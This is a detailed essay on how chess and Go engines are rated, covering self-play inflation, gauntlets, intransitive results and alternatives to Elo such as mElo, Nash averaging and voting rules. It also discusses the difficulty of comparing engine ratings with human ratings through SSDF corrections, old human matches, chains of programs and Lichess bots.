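AlphaZero learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go with a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) bases its chess ratings on a tournament, played at one second a move, between successive versions of AlphaZero and one outside engine, Stockfish 8. The researchers fixed Stockfish's rating at its publicly available value. AlphaZero started from random play, as Leela Zero did, but its rating scale therefore did not depend on measuring all of its improvement from that point. On this scale, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

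Fixing Stockfish's rating sets the overall level of AlphaZero's rating curve but doesn't guarantee that the gaps between its points are accurate. Two versions of AlphaZero that are both well above or well below Stockfish are still rated partly through games against each other.

The head-to-head match is easier to interpret. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none at one minute a move. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo, with a 95% range from about 68 to 134 if we treat the games as independent. The result applies to that version of Stockfish, running on 64 processor threads, against AlphaZero on DeepMind's own chips.

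In shogi, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion program, which converts to a lead of about 400 Elo. This is about four times its Elo lead over the best chess program, but the two leads aren't directly comparable. The researchers point out that frequent draws between strong chess players tend to compress the Elo scale compared with shogi or Go.

For AlphaZero, the researchers also dropped AlphaGo Zero's promotion test. They updated a single network continually and used its latest version to generate the training games. Because they no longer selected match winners, luck in a promotion match couldn't push the ratings up. However, the process also didn't check that the latest network was stronger than an earlier one before using it to generate games.

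### When self-play shows too little

Self-play can also understate an improvement. CRoberson, who wrote the chess engine Ares, changed how it makes and defends against a certain kind of attack on the king. The new version gained 28 Elo against the old one. But the old version never made such attacks, so the games didn't test the new version's better defence. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large.

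The argument is sound, but the factor of two is a guess. It assumes that defending well against these attacks is worth as much as making them, and CRoberson didn't report a match against other engines. The new attacks would also gain less against opponents that already defend well. The total could be higher or lower than 28.

In the extreme case, a fix makes no difference in self-play because neither version of the engine can exploit the weakness it corrects. The same fix could help a lot against an engine that does exploit the weakness. The developer of the engine Andscacs tested every change against both his previous version and Stockfish, and reported that a change was often good against one and bad against the other.

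Self-play can understate the gains from some changes and still produce ratings that are too high. A developer who accepts changes based only on self-play will tend to discard fixes whose value doesn't show up there and keep the changes that do best against a related version of the engine. On average, the accepted changes will then look better in self-play than against other opponents.

### Outside opponents and what they cost

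The obvious remedy is to play unrelated engines, usually in a gauntlet. In *Self testing vs Gauntlets* (jackk03), an engine author who could run only about 200 games per test asked whether to play them against the previous version or against other engines. JoAnn Peeler, another engine programmer, recommended both. She uses self-play with a sequential test to decide whether to accept each change. Before a release, she plays her engine against 10 to 15 others, about half of them weaker and half stronger, to estimate how much it has gained.

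The main drawback of a gauntlet is that it takes more games. In self-play, every game compares the new version with the old one directly. In a gauntlet, both versions play other engines, and the gain is the difference between two separately measured results. If each version plays half of the games, the standard error of that difference is twice that of a self-play match with the same total. A developer therefore needs four times as many games for the same precision.

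If an improvement is worth only 70% as much against other engines as in self-play, a gauntlet needs about twice as many games to detect it as it would if the gain were the same size. At a 40% draw rate, detecting a gain of 5 Elo in self-play takes 11,100 games, while detecting the same improvement with a gauntlet would take about 90,000. If the old version already has a precise rating against the same opponents, the gauntlet needs only about 23,000.

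jackk03 estimated that with 200 games and the same draw rate, the margin of error would be about 37 Elo either way in self-play and about 75 in a gauntlet split between the two versions. Another user in the thread, pgg106, said that gauntlets also don't fit the logic of the sequential test or the common tools for running it. That is a good reason to keep self-play for deciding on individual changes. But Raoul Voetdijk developed strategies that worked only against his own engine, and he found the false sense of progress disheartening.

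A simpler remedy is to discount the self-play result. Graham Banks, the CCRL tester, said in the same thread that he expects about 70% of the gain an author claims from self-testing. He gave no data, and his estimate may partly reflect the compression that Bayeselo's old draw setting caused on CCRL's lists. A discount that suits one release wouldn't correct a long chain of promotions. Leela Zero, for example, kept only about 21% of its self-play gain when it was tested against ELF.

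Developers can remove some of the inflation without any outside engine. If they repeat each promotion match and set the rating from the new games alone, the rating excludes the luck that may have helped a network pass, but each network that passes needs up to twice as many games. They can also play the newest version directly against a much older one, as Stockfish's developers do in long matches against past releases, instead of adding up the small gains between versions. Neither method exposes a weakness that all the versions share.

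Bill Spight suggested training Leela Zero against ELF for a while instead of against itself. He thought it would help to develop at least two strong programs at once, so that each could find the other's weaknesses. This requires a second program of similar strength, and the trained program may learn to beat that one opponent. A rating based on games against the same opponent would then no longer be an independent check.

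A fixed outside opponent also becomes less useful as the engine improves. When ELF won 70% of its games against Leela Zero, the match measured the gap between them well. If Leela Zero had improved until it won 99% of the games, the score would have been too lopsided to measure the gap. The testers would then have needed a stronger outside opponent, which may not exist for the best engine in the world.

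## Can one number predict which engine beats which?

Summed self-play gains are too high partly because the rating gap between an engine's first and last versions doesn't equal the sum of the gaps between successive versions. The Elo formula assumes that gaps add up for any set of players, so a rating list of unrelated engines can have the same fault.

Elo assumes that results are transitive and additive. Transitive means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Additive means that the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Additivity implies transitivity, but not the reverse.

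Suppose transitivity fails, so that engine A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. If each pair plays 100 games, each engine scores 100 points from 200 games, so all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts 50% for every pairing, and every prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

Now suppose only additivity fails. A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Each score is a ratio of three points won to one lost, so Elo predicts nine to one, or 90%, for A against C. If A really scores 80%, Elo still orders the three players correctly, but its scale is wrong. A joint fit to all three results, with equal numbers of games, is off by about five percentage points on every pairing. It predicts 70% instead of 75% for A against B and for B against C, and 85% instead of 80% for A against C.

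*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a test for whether Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results exactly. The test converts each head-to-head score to an Elo gap and adds the gaps around a loop, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Elo ratings can do this if and only if the sum is zero for every three players. In the 60% cycle, each gap is about 70 points and the sum is 211. In the second example, the sum is 191 + 191 − 241 = 141.

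### Who plays whom

When the loops don't sum to zero, the ratings depend on the schedule. In the second example, each choice of pairings gives a different set of ratings:

| Pairs that play each other | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 191 | 191 | 382 |
| A–B and A–C | 191 | 50 | 241 |
| A–C and B–C | 50 | 191 | 241 |
| All three, equally often | 149 | 149 | 298 |

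The players' strengths are the same in every row. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that this happens whenever results are not additive. At least two schedules then lead to different final ratings, and infinitely many sets of final ratings are possible. Ratings are final when the expected change from the next game is zero for every player. The paper also proves that each fixed schedule that links all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. Ratings can therefore settle and look reliable while still depending on the choice of opponents. The proofs do not cover draws.

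CCRL's 580-point gap between Stockfish 17.1 and Rybka 4.1 comes from chains of closer matches, similar to the first row of the table. If the true gaps along a chain don't sum to the true gap between the two engines, more games along the same chain won't correct the total. A direct match would reveal the error, though its lopsided score would measure the gap poorly.

In the 60% cycle, the schedule can even place an engine above one that usually beats it. If A and C each play only B, A is rated 141 points above C, although C would beat A in 60% of their games.

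### Copies in the pool

Adding a copy of an existing engine also changes the schedule. Suppose that a second copy of B joins the 60% cycle, scores 50% against the original, and plays A and C with the same results as the original. A now has another opponent it beats, and C has another it loses to. If every pair plays equally often and the average rating stays at zero, the fit gives:

| Copies of B in the pool | A | Each B | C | Predicted score of A against C (true score 40%) |
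|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +17 | 0 | −17 | 55% |
| 10 | +53 | 0 | −53 | 65% |

With ten copies of B, A leads C by 106 points. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) explains the underlying problem for the simplest rating, a player's average result. Averaging over all opponents assumes that a player is equally likely to meet each of them, so ten copies of B count as ten opponents even though they pose only one challenge.

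Adding copies of one engine to the pool can also hide a gap in strength between two others, even when the results are transitive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B in the pool, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten, the paper reports a prediction of only 63%, because the close games against B outweigh the one-sided games between A and C.

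Engine lists contain many near-copies because testers keep old versions for comparison. If an engine's style works especially well against one family of programs, its rating will rise as it plays more members of that family. CCRL's testers limit this effect by avoiding over-played pairings, but an engine can still play many games against a family of twenty versions because each version counts as a separate pairing.

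### A player that beats everyone and ranks second

Elo can also put players in the wrong order when there is no cycle. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) describe three players. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second easily beats the third. Suppose the first scores 55% against each opponent, the second scores 95% against the third, and all pairs play equally often. The first player then totals 1.10 points per round and the second 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. The Elo fit rates the second player about 77 points above the first and predicts that it will score 61% in their games, but it actually scores 45%.

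With equal schedules, Elo ranks players by their total scores. If the first player has the same score against each of the other two, the second player therefore gets the higher rating whenever that score is less than (1 + δ)/3, where δ is the second player's score against the third. If δ is 0.95, the first player could beat the second 64% of the time and still have the lower rating.

Reckless may have benefited in this way in TCEC's Season 29 Premier Division, where it finished above Leela even though it scored worse against Stockfish. Eight games per pairing are too few to tell.

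Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. They multiply the difference in strength by both players' consistencies before converting it to a score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−cA × cB × (sA − sB)/400))

Here s is strength and c is consistency. A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. If every consistency is 1, the formula is the ordinary Elo formula. In the example with scores of 75%, 75% and 80%, strengths of 120, 0 and −120 with consistencies of 1, 1.58 and 1 reproduce all three results. This is unremarkable, because with three players, two numbers each are always enough to match the three results.

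The disc decomposition gives each player two coordinates, u and v, and sets the log-odds of A beating B to uA × vB − vA × uB. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a single component of this kind, with one pair of coordinates per player, describes either a fully transitive set of players or a fully cyclic one, apart from borderline cases. The results are cyclic if the smallest convex shape enclosing the players' points (u, v) contains the origin. Otherwise, the coordinates can be rewritten so that every v is positive, and then u/v measures a player's strength and v its consistency. Any table of results is a sum of such components, at most one of which is transitive.

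The researchers tested the method on tables of results from many games, mostly between computer players. They hid 20% of the pairings and predicted the missing scores. On average across the games, the decomposition predicted these scores better than Elo did, with the largest improvements in games known to be cyclic, such as simplified poker. In randomly generated games, models with more numbers per player did worse because they fitted the noise.

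They also analyzed more than 4.7 million Lichess games between strong human players. When they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, every consistency was positive, so the main component was transitive. Tournament results from the video game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even when each pair had met at least 200 times. The chess result supports ranking players in a single order, but it concerns only the largest component, so smaller cycles could remain. People who play each other that often online may also be unusually well matched. The data include no matches between leading engines.

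Adding a second number for each engine's consistency makes the ratings less precise unless more games are played, and detecting small gaps between top engines already takes thousands. The ranking also becomes harder to read, because an engine with lower strength but a different consistency may beat weak opponents by a wider margin.

### A cycle among Go programs

DeepMind's published results for early versions of AlphaGo contain a clear cycle among two reduced versions and Zen, an older Go program. One reduced version used AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used its policy network, which suggests moves. Tuyls and others pointed out the cycle, and Balduzzi and colleagues later analyzed it again.

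| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues developed for such cases. It keeps the ordinary rating and adds one or more pairs of numbers for each player. With one pair, x and y, the predicted gap is:

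gap = rating of A − rating of B + (xA × yB − yA × xB)

The extra term is positive for one player and negative for the other, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. For the 60% cycle, we can give the three players equal ratings and place their (x, y) points at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. If the triangle is the right size, the predicted score is 60% for the favoured player in every pairing.

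mElo's fit to the Go results is less impressive than it looks in the table. The researchers rated eight programs, which form only 28 pairs, and mElo describes the programs with up to 24 numbers, so it should come close to the results it was fitted to. The cycle is in the results whichever model is used, but the programs were incomplete versions of AlphaGo, so the cycle may be weak evidence about finished programs.

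mElo also gives up the simple ranking. In a pure cycle, its ratings are equal and the extra numbers don't show which player is best, because none is. Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies can still distort it.

### Spinning tops

Cycles seem to matter less among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many games have the shape of a spinning top. Its height represents strength, and its width the number of players at that strength who form cycles. Few ways of playing lose to everyone, so the shape is narrow at the bottom. Middling players have many styles that counter one another, so the middle is wide. Among the strongest players, they argue, the shape narrows again because the outcome depends mostly on skill rather than style.

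To test this, they generated about 1,000 players for each of several games by running two standard search methods at different depths and with different random seeds. They added players that tried to lose, to cover the lowest levels of strength. After every pair had played, they sorted the players using Nash clustering. This method finds a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, puts its members in the first cluster, removes them and repeats with the rest. In a purely transitive game, every cluster has one member. A large cluster means that many players of similar strength counter one another.

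In all the real games tested, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends. Games devised for game theory did not follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide forces between battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength.

The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but this is weak evidence about real players, because nobody writes engines that play the way the proof requires. In the proof, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes its identity. The opponent reads the pattern, and the two then steer the game to the result given in a table, with one of them losing on purpose.

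Two studies of human games report the same spinning-top shape. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) sampled games from a collection of over a billion played on Lichess and another online server, and grouped the players into bands by rating. Cycles between bands were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the shape in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

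The chess study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It compares rating bands, so it can't detect a cycle among three individual players. Where two bands had played no games, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts. Elo's predictions contain no cycles, so this makes cycles rare at ratings with few players. Where bands had played only a few games, luck could create cycles. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so the peak in cycles there may partly reflect having more data. That possibility weakens Sanjaya and colleagues' suggestion that players get stuck at those ratings because so many styles counter theirs.

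The findings are only somewhat reassuring for leading engines. The Go board in the simulations was 3×3, small enough for a search to play almost perfectly, and even there the strongest players formed clusters with more than one member. The best chess or Go engines are stronger than all their rivals, but that doesn't tell us how close they are to the tip. Strong Go programs have also lost to much weaker opponents trained specifically to beat them.

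Having fewer cycles also doesn't make rating gaps additive. Even when players have a clear order with no cycles, their ratings can predict the wrong scores, as in the example with 75%, 75% and 80%.

Published matches rarely have enough games to show whether three particular engines form a cycle. With 30 games per pairing and three quarters of them drawn, each Elo gap has a margin of error of about 63, so the sum of the gaps around the loop has a margin of about 109. With 1,000 games per pairing, the margin on the sum falls to about 19. If each engine leads the next by 10 Elo, the gaps sum to 30, which 1,000 games per pairing would probably detect and 30 wouldn't. Missing such a cycle would do little harm, because Elo's predictions would be off by only about 1.4 points per 100 games. Large cycles between leading engines would make a rating list misleading, but they would also be easier to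 notice.

### Choosing the opponents by game theory

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose Nash averaging, a rating method designed to ignore copies of players. It finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of players from the pool that no other mixture can beat on average. If there are several, it uses the most evenly spread one. Each player's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

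In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a weight of one third each, and all their ratings are zero. If more copies of B join, they share B's third with the original and the ratings stay at zero, however many copies there are.

The drawback is that most opponents no longer affect the ratings. In an additive pool with one best engine, the mixture consists of that engine alone, so every other engine's rating depends only on its score against the best. Weak engines would score close to zero against it, which would make their ratings very imprecise. The method also ignores which opponents an engine will actually face.

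The ratings can jump as well. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, converted to scores, the first player scores 82% against the second, and the second scores 82% against the third. While the third player scores slightly more than 50% against the first, the three form a cycle and have the same rating. Once that score falls slightly below 50%, the whole mixture shifts to the first player, and the second player's rating drops by about 260 Elo even though its own results have barely changed. Leading engines often score close to 50% against each other, so a few lucky games could cause such a jump.

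Lanctot and colleagues saw a similar instability when they rated eight programs on 54 Atari video games, treating each game as an opponent. Nash averaging gave weight to only four of the games. When they added a program that plays at random and a set of human scores, it again gave weight to four games, but only one of the original four was among them.

Nash averaging may be more useful for choosing test opponents than for publishing ratings. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used it to pick three evaluation teams with different styles from a population of ten. An engine author could choose a gauntlet the same way, so that near-copies don't take the places of more varied opponents.

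### Treating games as votes

Lanctot and colleagues borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. They treat each game as a voter that ranks the players who took part, and combine the votes with an established voting rule. They compare nine rules on three properties:

| Property | Meaning for engines | Rules that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | An engine that beats every other head to head comes first | Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny–Young, Schulze, maximal lotteries |
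| Clone consistency | Adding near-copies doesn't change the ranking | Ranked pairs, Schulze, maximal lotteries |
| Population consistency | If two separate sets of games produce the same winner, so do the combined games | Approval, Borda, plurality, maximal lotteries |

A Condorcet-consistent rule would correctly rank Bertrand and colleagues' first player above the second. But copies of a player can still distort rankings under Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents each player beats. In the 60% cycle, each player beats one opponent, so all three tie. If the pool contains two copies of B, A beats two opponents and comes first.

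No rule that always names a definite winner can have both Condorcet and population consistency. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by giving each player a probability instead. The method works much like Nash averaging, but uses the difference between votes for and against each player instead of log-odds. In the 60% cycle, A, B and C each get a probability of one third, and copies of B share B's third. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation.

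One study used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and form alliances, to test whether voting rules predict results better than Elo. It split the games at random 50 times, each time using about 28,000 to rank the players and the rest to count how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order to their ranking. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors. Two versions of approval voting also did significantly better than Elo, while the Borda rule did significantly worse.

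The result may not carry over to chess, which has two players and no alliances. The test also measured only the players' finishing order, and a voting rule ignores the margin of victory. Copeland's rule treats a match won by 501 points to 499 the same as one won by 900 to 100, so luck would decide many comparisons between leading engines. An engine tester who wants to know whether a new version will score 52% or 60% against a rival needs the scores.

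## How can an engine's rating be compared with a human's?

The current engine lists include no games against humans, so an engine's rating of 3650 can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's 2650. Earlier, the Swedish group SSDF used games against humans to set the level of its list, and engines played matches against leading grandmasters until 2006. Since then, people have had to estimate the gap through older programs, online servers or games in which the engine gives a handicap.

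### SSDF's games against humans

SSDF played several hundred games between computers and humans in serious tournaments and aligned its rating list with the results, according to its own description, which Graham Laight quoted in *Re*, a post to the Computer Chess Club forum (Laight, 1999). The list used the Swedish rating scale, and SSDF warned that American ratings were about 50 points higher. It also admitted that meaningful games against humans were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved.

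Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists the corrections that followed from these comparisons:

| Year | Change to every rating on the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

SSDF corrected its rating list against human games seven times and lowered it each time, by about 280 points in total. Random errors in the human games would have raised the list in some of those corrections, so seven cuts in a row suggest that games between computers kept inflating the newest programs' ratings.

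SSDF's rating cut in 2000 came after a public argument. In December 1999, its list had the program Chess Tiger at 2696. Laight doubted that this could be correct, noting that only 11 human players had a higher FIDE rating. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, replied that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings above 2800. The following summer, SSDF took 100 points off every rating, lowering Chess Tiger to 2596, because the top of the list was too high compared with humans.

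*More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data* (Koroljow, September 2000) is an independent check based on 168 games in which 30 combinations of program and computer played humans with FIDE ratings. The programs won 78, drew 60 and lost 30, a score of 64.3% against opponents with an average rating of 2419. The Elo formula gives a lead of 102 points for that score, or a rating of 2521. Koroljow got 2542 because he calculated the expected score for each opponent separately. The humans' ratings ran from 2035 to 2795. The weakest lower the average but raise the programs' expected score only a little, because the Elo curve is already flat there.

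He then simulated the 168 games a million times for each rating he tried, and found that an average rating between 2504 and 2579 was compatible with the result. When he allowed the programs' strengths to vary over 400 points, the upper limit rose to 2595. The average covers computers ranging from a 200 MHz Pentium to machines with eight processors, so it can't confirm the rating of any one program. But it fits a list whose best program is rated near 2600 better than one whose best program is rated near 2700.

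Another forum user, Tomic (2000), argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that lowering every rating by the same amount was the wrong fix. He thought the list put the best programs too high and the worst too low, because all the programs had similar strengths and weaknesses, which exaggerated the gaps between them. He suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300 for games between computers, and finding the exact number from human results at both ends of the list, but he gave no measurement of it. With 300, a gap of 400 points between two programs would shrink to 300. His explanation resembles the one for self-play inflation, and the seven cuts are what we would expect if he was right, because a stretched scale needs a new correction each time the leading program improves.

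SSDF made its last correction to the level of its list in 2000. By May 2023 the list was based on 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, and SSDF stopped publishing it at the end of that year. The list's level still depended on a few hundred games that humans had played more than twenty years earlier.

### The last matches on level terms

Matches between engines and leading players were a second way to link the two rating scales, and Regan collected the match scores. The table uses the Elo formula to convert each score to a rating lead. Its last column shows what the lead would be if the engine had scored half a point less.

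| Year | Engine | Opponent | Engine's score | Engine's lead in Elo | With half a point less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 out of 6 | −120 | −191 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 | 58 | 0 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 0 | −44 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 0 | −58 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2 out of 4 | 0 | −89 |
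| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 417 | 280 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 120 | 58 |

The 2006 match is the last in Regan's table between an engine and a leading grandmaster on equal terms. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in South America. Every later event in the table is between computers.

These matches were too short to give any engine a reliable rating on the human scale. Regan counts at most a dozen games under tournament conditions for any major version of a program. The US federation calls a human's rating provisional until it is based on more than 25 games.

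The 2002 match allows a rough check of SSDF's corrected list. Deep Fritz 7.0, which drew with Kramnik in Bahrain, was rated 2763 on that list, according to ChessBase's *Did Kramnik really play against the world's strongest program?* (2002). If half of the eight games were draws, the 95% range for Deep Fritz's strength extends 186 points either side of Kramnik's. A rating of 2763 falls inside that range for any rating a world champion is likely to have had, but so would 2700 or 2900. ChessBase, which sells Fritz, also notes that SSDF tested the program on the same hardware as its rivals, which may have been slower than the machine in Bahrain.

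Games against weaker humans were easier to arrange, but they gave inconsistent answers. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) reported that the engine Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two events in Argentina. Its opponents in the grandmaster event had an average rating of 2445, so its performance rating was about 2740. Its opponents in the other event were 120 points weaker, so the same score gave 2620. Sonas settled on 2700 to 2720. SSDF rated Shredder 7.04 at 2791 at the end of that year, so its list may already have been too high again, although different hardware could explain some of the difference.

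Sonas also found signs that the strongest engines scored progressively worse than the formula predicted once they were more than 100 points ahead of a human, and better than predicted against humans rated above 2600. If so, an engine's rating against humans depended on which players the organizers invited. Sonas was still in the middle of his research and offered these findings as provisional. He was more certain that human games were worth playing, because he had found that one game against a human counted twice as much as one against a computer in estimating an engine's strength.

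Cost was already an obstacle in 1999, when Laight estimated that another event like the Aegon tournament, a yearly contest between humans and computers in the Netherlands, would cost about $120,000. Laight doubted that sponsors would pay, since IBM had used up most of the publicity. In January 2026, Yves De Billoëz called for games between engines and humans in the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026). He wanted the engines to play without their endgame databases and with only as much opening knowledge as a grandmaster could memorize. John Kominek, who runs his own engine experiments, answered that it might happen if a sponsor put up a lot of prize money.

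### What an untested lead predicts

Without such games, comparing an engine with a human requires extrapolation. For a human rated 2840, Carlsen's rating in January 2026, the Elo formula predicts one point in 107 games against an engine rated 3650, or about one draw in 53 games. Against an engine rated 4093, it predicts about one draw in 680. The same engine can have both ratings, since Stockfish is rated about 3650 on CCRL's 40/15 list and 4093 on its Fischer Random list.

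A match would have to be very long to tell these predictions apart. If the human never wins and the true rate of draws is one in 53 games, the human would have to lose 159 games in a row before the result became less than 5% likely. Regan puts the number of notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions, over forty years, in the low hundreds.

The formula is also doubtful across such large rating gaps, even between humans. In *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, an analysis for FIDE, Sonas (2024) looked at five years of rated games at standard time controls. Against opponents rated close to 1400, players rated near 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300 all scored more than the formula predicted. Sonas concluded that human ratings are too spread out, though less so above 2000. If the same is true between humans and engines, a 2840 player would draw more than one game in 53.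 Kominek guesses that the cause is that humans can steer for a quick draw when they want one. If a player could do that in one game out of twenty, no engine could lead them by more than 636 points.

In 1990, two groups used similar evidence from engine games to project how strong chess programs would become, and their projections differed by hundreds of rating points. The team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, projected that a version searching 14 or 15 plies ahead would reach a rating of 3400. The programmer Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship level in any foreseeable time. It took games against Kasparov to resolve the disagreement. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections, and a 1998 chart put it at 2700 to 2750 with a search of 13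 plies.

### Chains of older programs

The most obvious substitute for new games against humans is old ones. If humans once played program A, program B beat A, and C beat B, adding the rating gaps between the programs to A's rating gives C a rating on the human scale. SSDF's list worked this way after 2000.

The method assumes that the first link is accurate and that the rating gaps can be added together. As with self-play, an error that affects every link in the same direction grows with the length of the chain, and playing more games doesn't remove it.

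SSDF's last leader, Leela, was rated 3586 at the end of 2023, 823 points above the Deep Fritz that drew with Kramnik. If Tomic's factor of 300 were right for the whole period, those 823 points would equal 617 on a human scale, and Leela's rating would be 3380. A human rated 2840 would then draw about one game in 12 against it, instead of one in 37 at 3586. Nobody has measured the factor for modern engines, so it is unknown which prediction is closer.

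Kominek built a chain of comparisons that went visibly wrong. He began with a tournament between several versions of Stockfish and other engines, each searching a fixed number of positions per move, and anchored the ratings to one engine's CCRL rating. Up to 262,144 positions per move, engines of broadly similar strength played one another. Above that, up to 537 million positions per move, each version of Stockfish played only weaker and stronger settings of itself.

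The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off, while those of Stockfish 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, flattened out at around 3600. Taken literally, these ratings would make the older versions some 400 points stronger at the highest settings, although Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would crush Stockfish 10 there. Stockfish 10 also came out ahead of Stockfish 11 in the chain, but when Kominek later played them against each other at 537 million positions per move, Stockfish 11 scored 55.6% over 648 games.

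Kominek attributes this to draws. The newer versions could always draw some of their games against stronger settings of themselves, which limits the gap at every step, while the older versions kept finding mistakes to exploit. Whatever the cause, the steps had different sizes for different engines, and he warned that such errors can be much larger than the published margins. He detected the problem by playing the missing matches. In a chain that starts with a human from 2002, the far end can't be checked this way.

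Chains in Go have the same weakness. The appendix of a paper on adversarial policies, which are programs trained to exploit the weaknesses of a particular Go engine, rates one version of AlphaZero between about 3170 and 3810 on a human scale, depending on which chain is used. The choice of chain therefore determines whether the program counts as superhuman. Against a human rated 3500, AlphaZero's expected score would be 13% at the lower rating and 86% at the higher one.

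### Ratings from online servers

Humans and programs still meet on servers such as Lichess, where a program can play under its own account as a bot and get a rating from the server. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that rates engines from controlled matches, runs a set of bots there in order to connect its own scale with that of Lichess. It fits a straight line:

Lichess rating = engine rating / 1.8225 + 987

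By this formula, 100 points on the engine scale correspond to only 55 on Lichess. The ratings of 3650 and 4093 don't come from the project's own scale, but if they did, they would convert to 2990 and 3233.

The project publishes both ratings for 13 bots, so we can compare the line with the data. The table lists five of them with their blitz ratings.

| Bot's engine | Engine rating | Lichess rating | Formula | Error of the formula |
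|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that plays random moves | 0 | 446 | 987 | 541 too high |
| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 1961 | 2203 | 242 too high |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2521 | 2350 | 171 too low |
| Reckless 0.9.0, one of three settings | 3303 | 2738 | 2799 | 61 too high |
| Stockfish 18, strongest of three settings | 3582 | 2981 | 2952 | 29 too low |

Without the random mover, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 115 points in blitz and 105 in bullet, which is faster. The bullet ratings also don't always put the bots in the right order. The strongest setting of Reckless is 214 points above the next strongest on the engine scale but seven points below it on Lichess. The project says the two scales are not directly comparable and has not yet applied the formula to its ratings.

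A program's opponents affect its rating even more than the errors in the line do. In a 2024 paper, Ruoss and colleagues rated a chess model that plays without search, which means it evaluates the position briefly instead of looking many moves ahead. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), the model was rated 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz and 2299 in a tournament of engines. The Computer Chess Index's line would convert 2299 to about 2250, 645 points below the model's rating against humans. Some of the gap could come from the use of a different engine scale. But a program that doesn't look ahead probably also makes tactical mistakes that engines punish and humans playing blitz often miss.

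On Lichess, the searchless model's rating of 2895 is only 86 points below the 2981 of Stockfish 18's strongest bot. This small gap is poor evidence that the model comes close to Stockfish, because the ratings are two years apart and the two programs may have had quite different opponents.

A Lichess rating needs a second conversion before it can be compared with a FIDE rating. Miłosz and colleagues note that online ratings are well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength. They add that nobody has tested any of the searchless networks at classical time controls, and that the only reported games outside online blitz are five against a player rated 2100. They therefore call their own network "master level" rather than "grandmaster".

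Miłosz and colleagues trained several variants of one searchless network and played them against one another. They used the original network as the anchor and fixed its rating at 2374, which an earlier paper about the same network had reported with a margin of 37. All other ratings are calculated relative to this anchor. The table shows how they change if the anchor's true rating is at either end of the margin.

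| Network | Difference from the original | If the original is 2337 | If it is 2374 | If it is 2411 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best variant | +16.6 ± 8.3 | 2354 | 2391 | 2428 |
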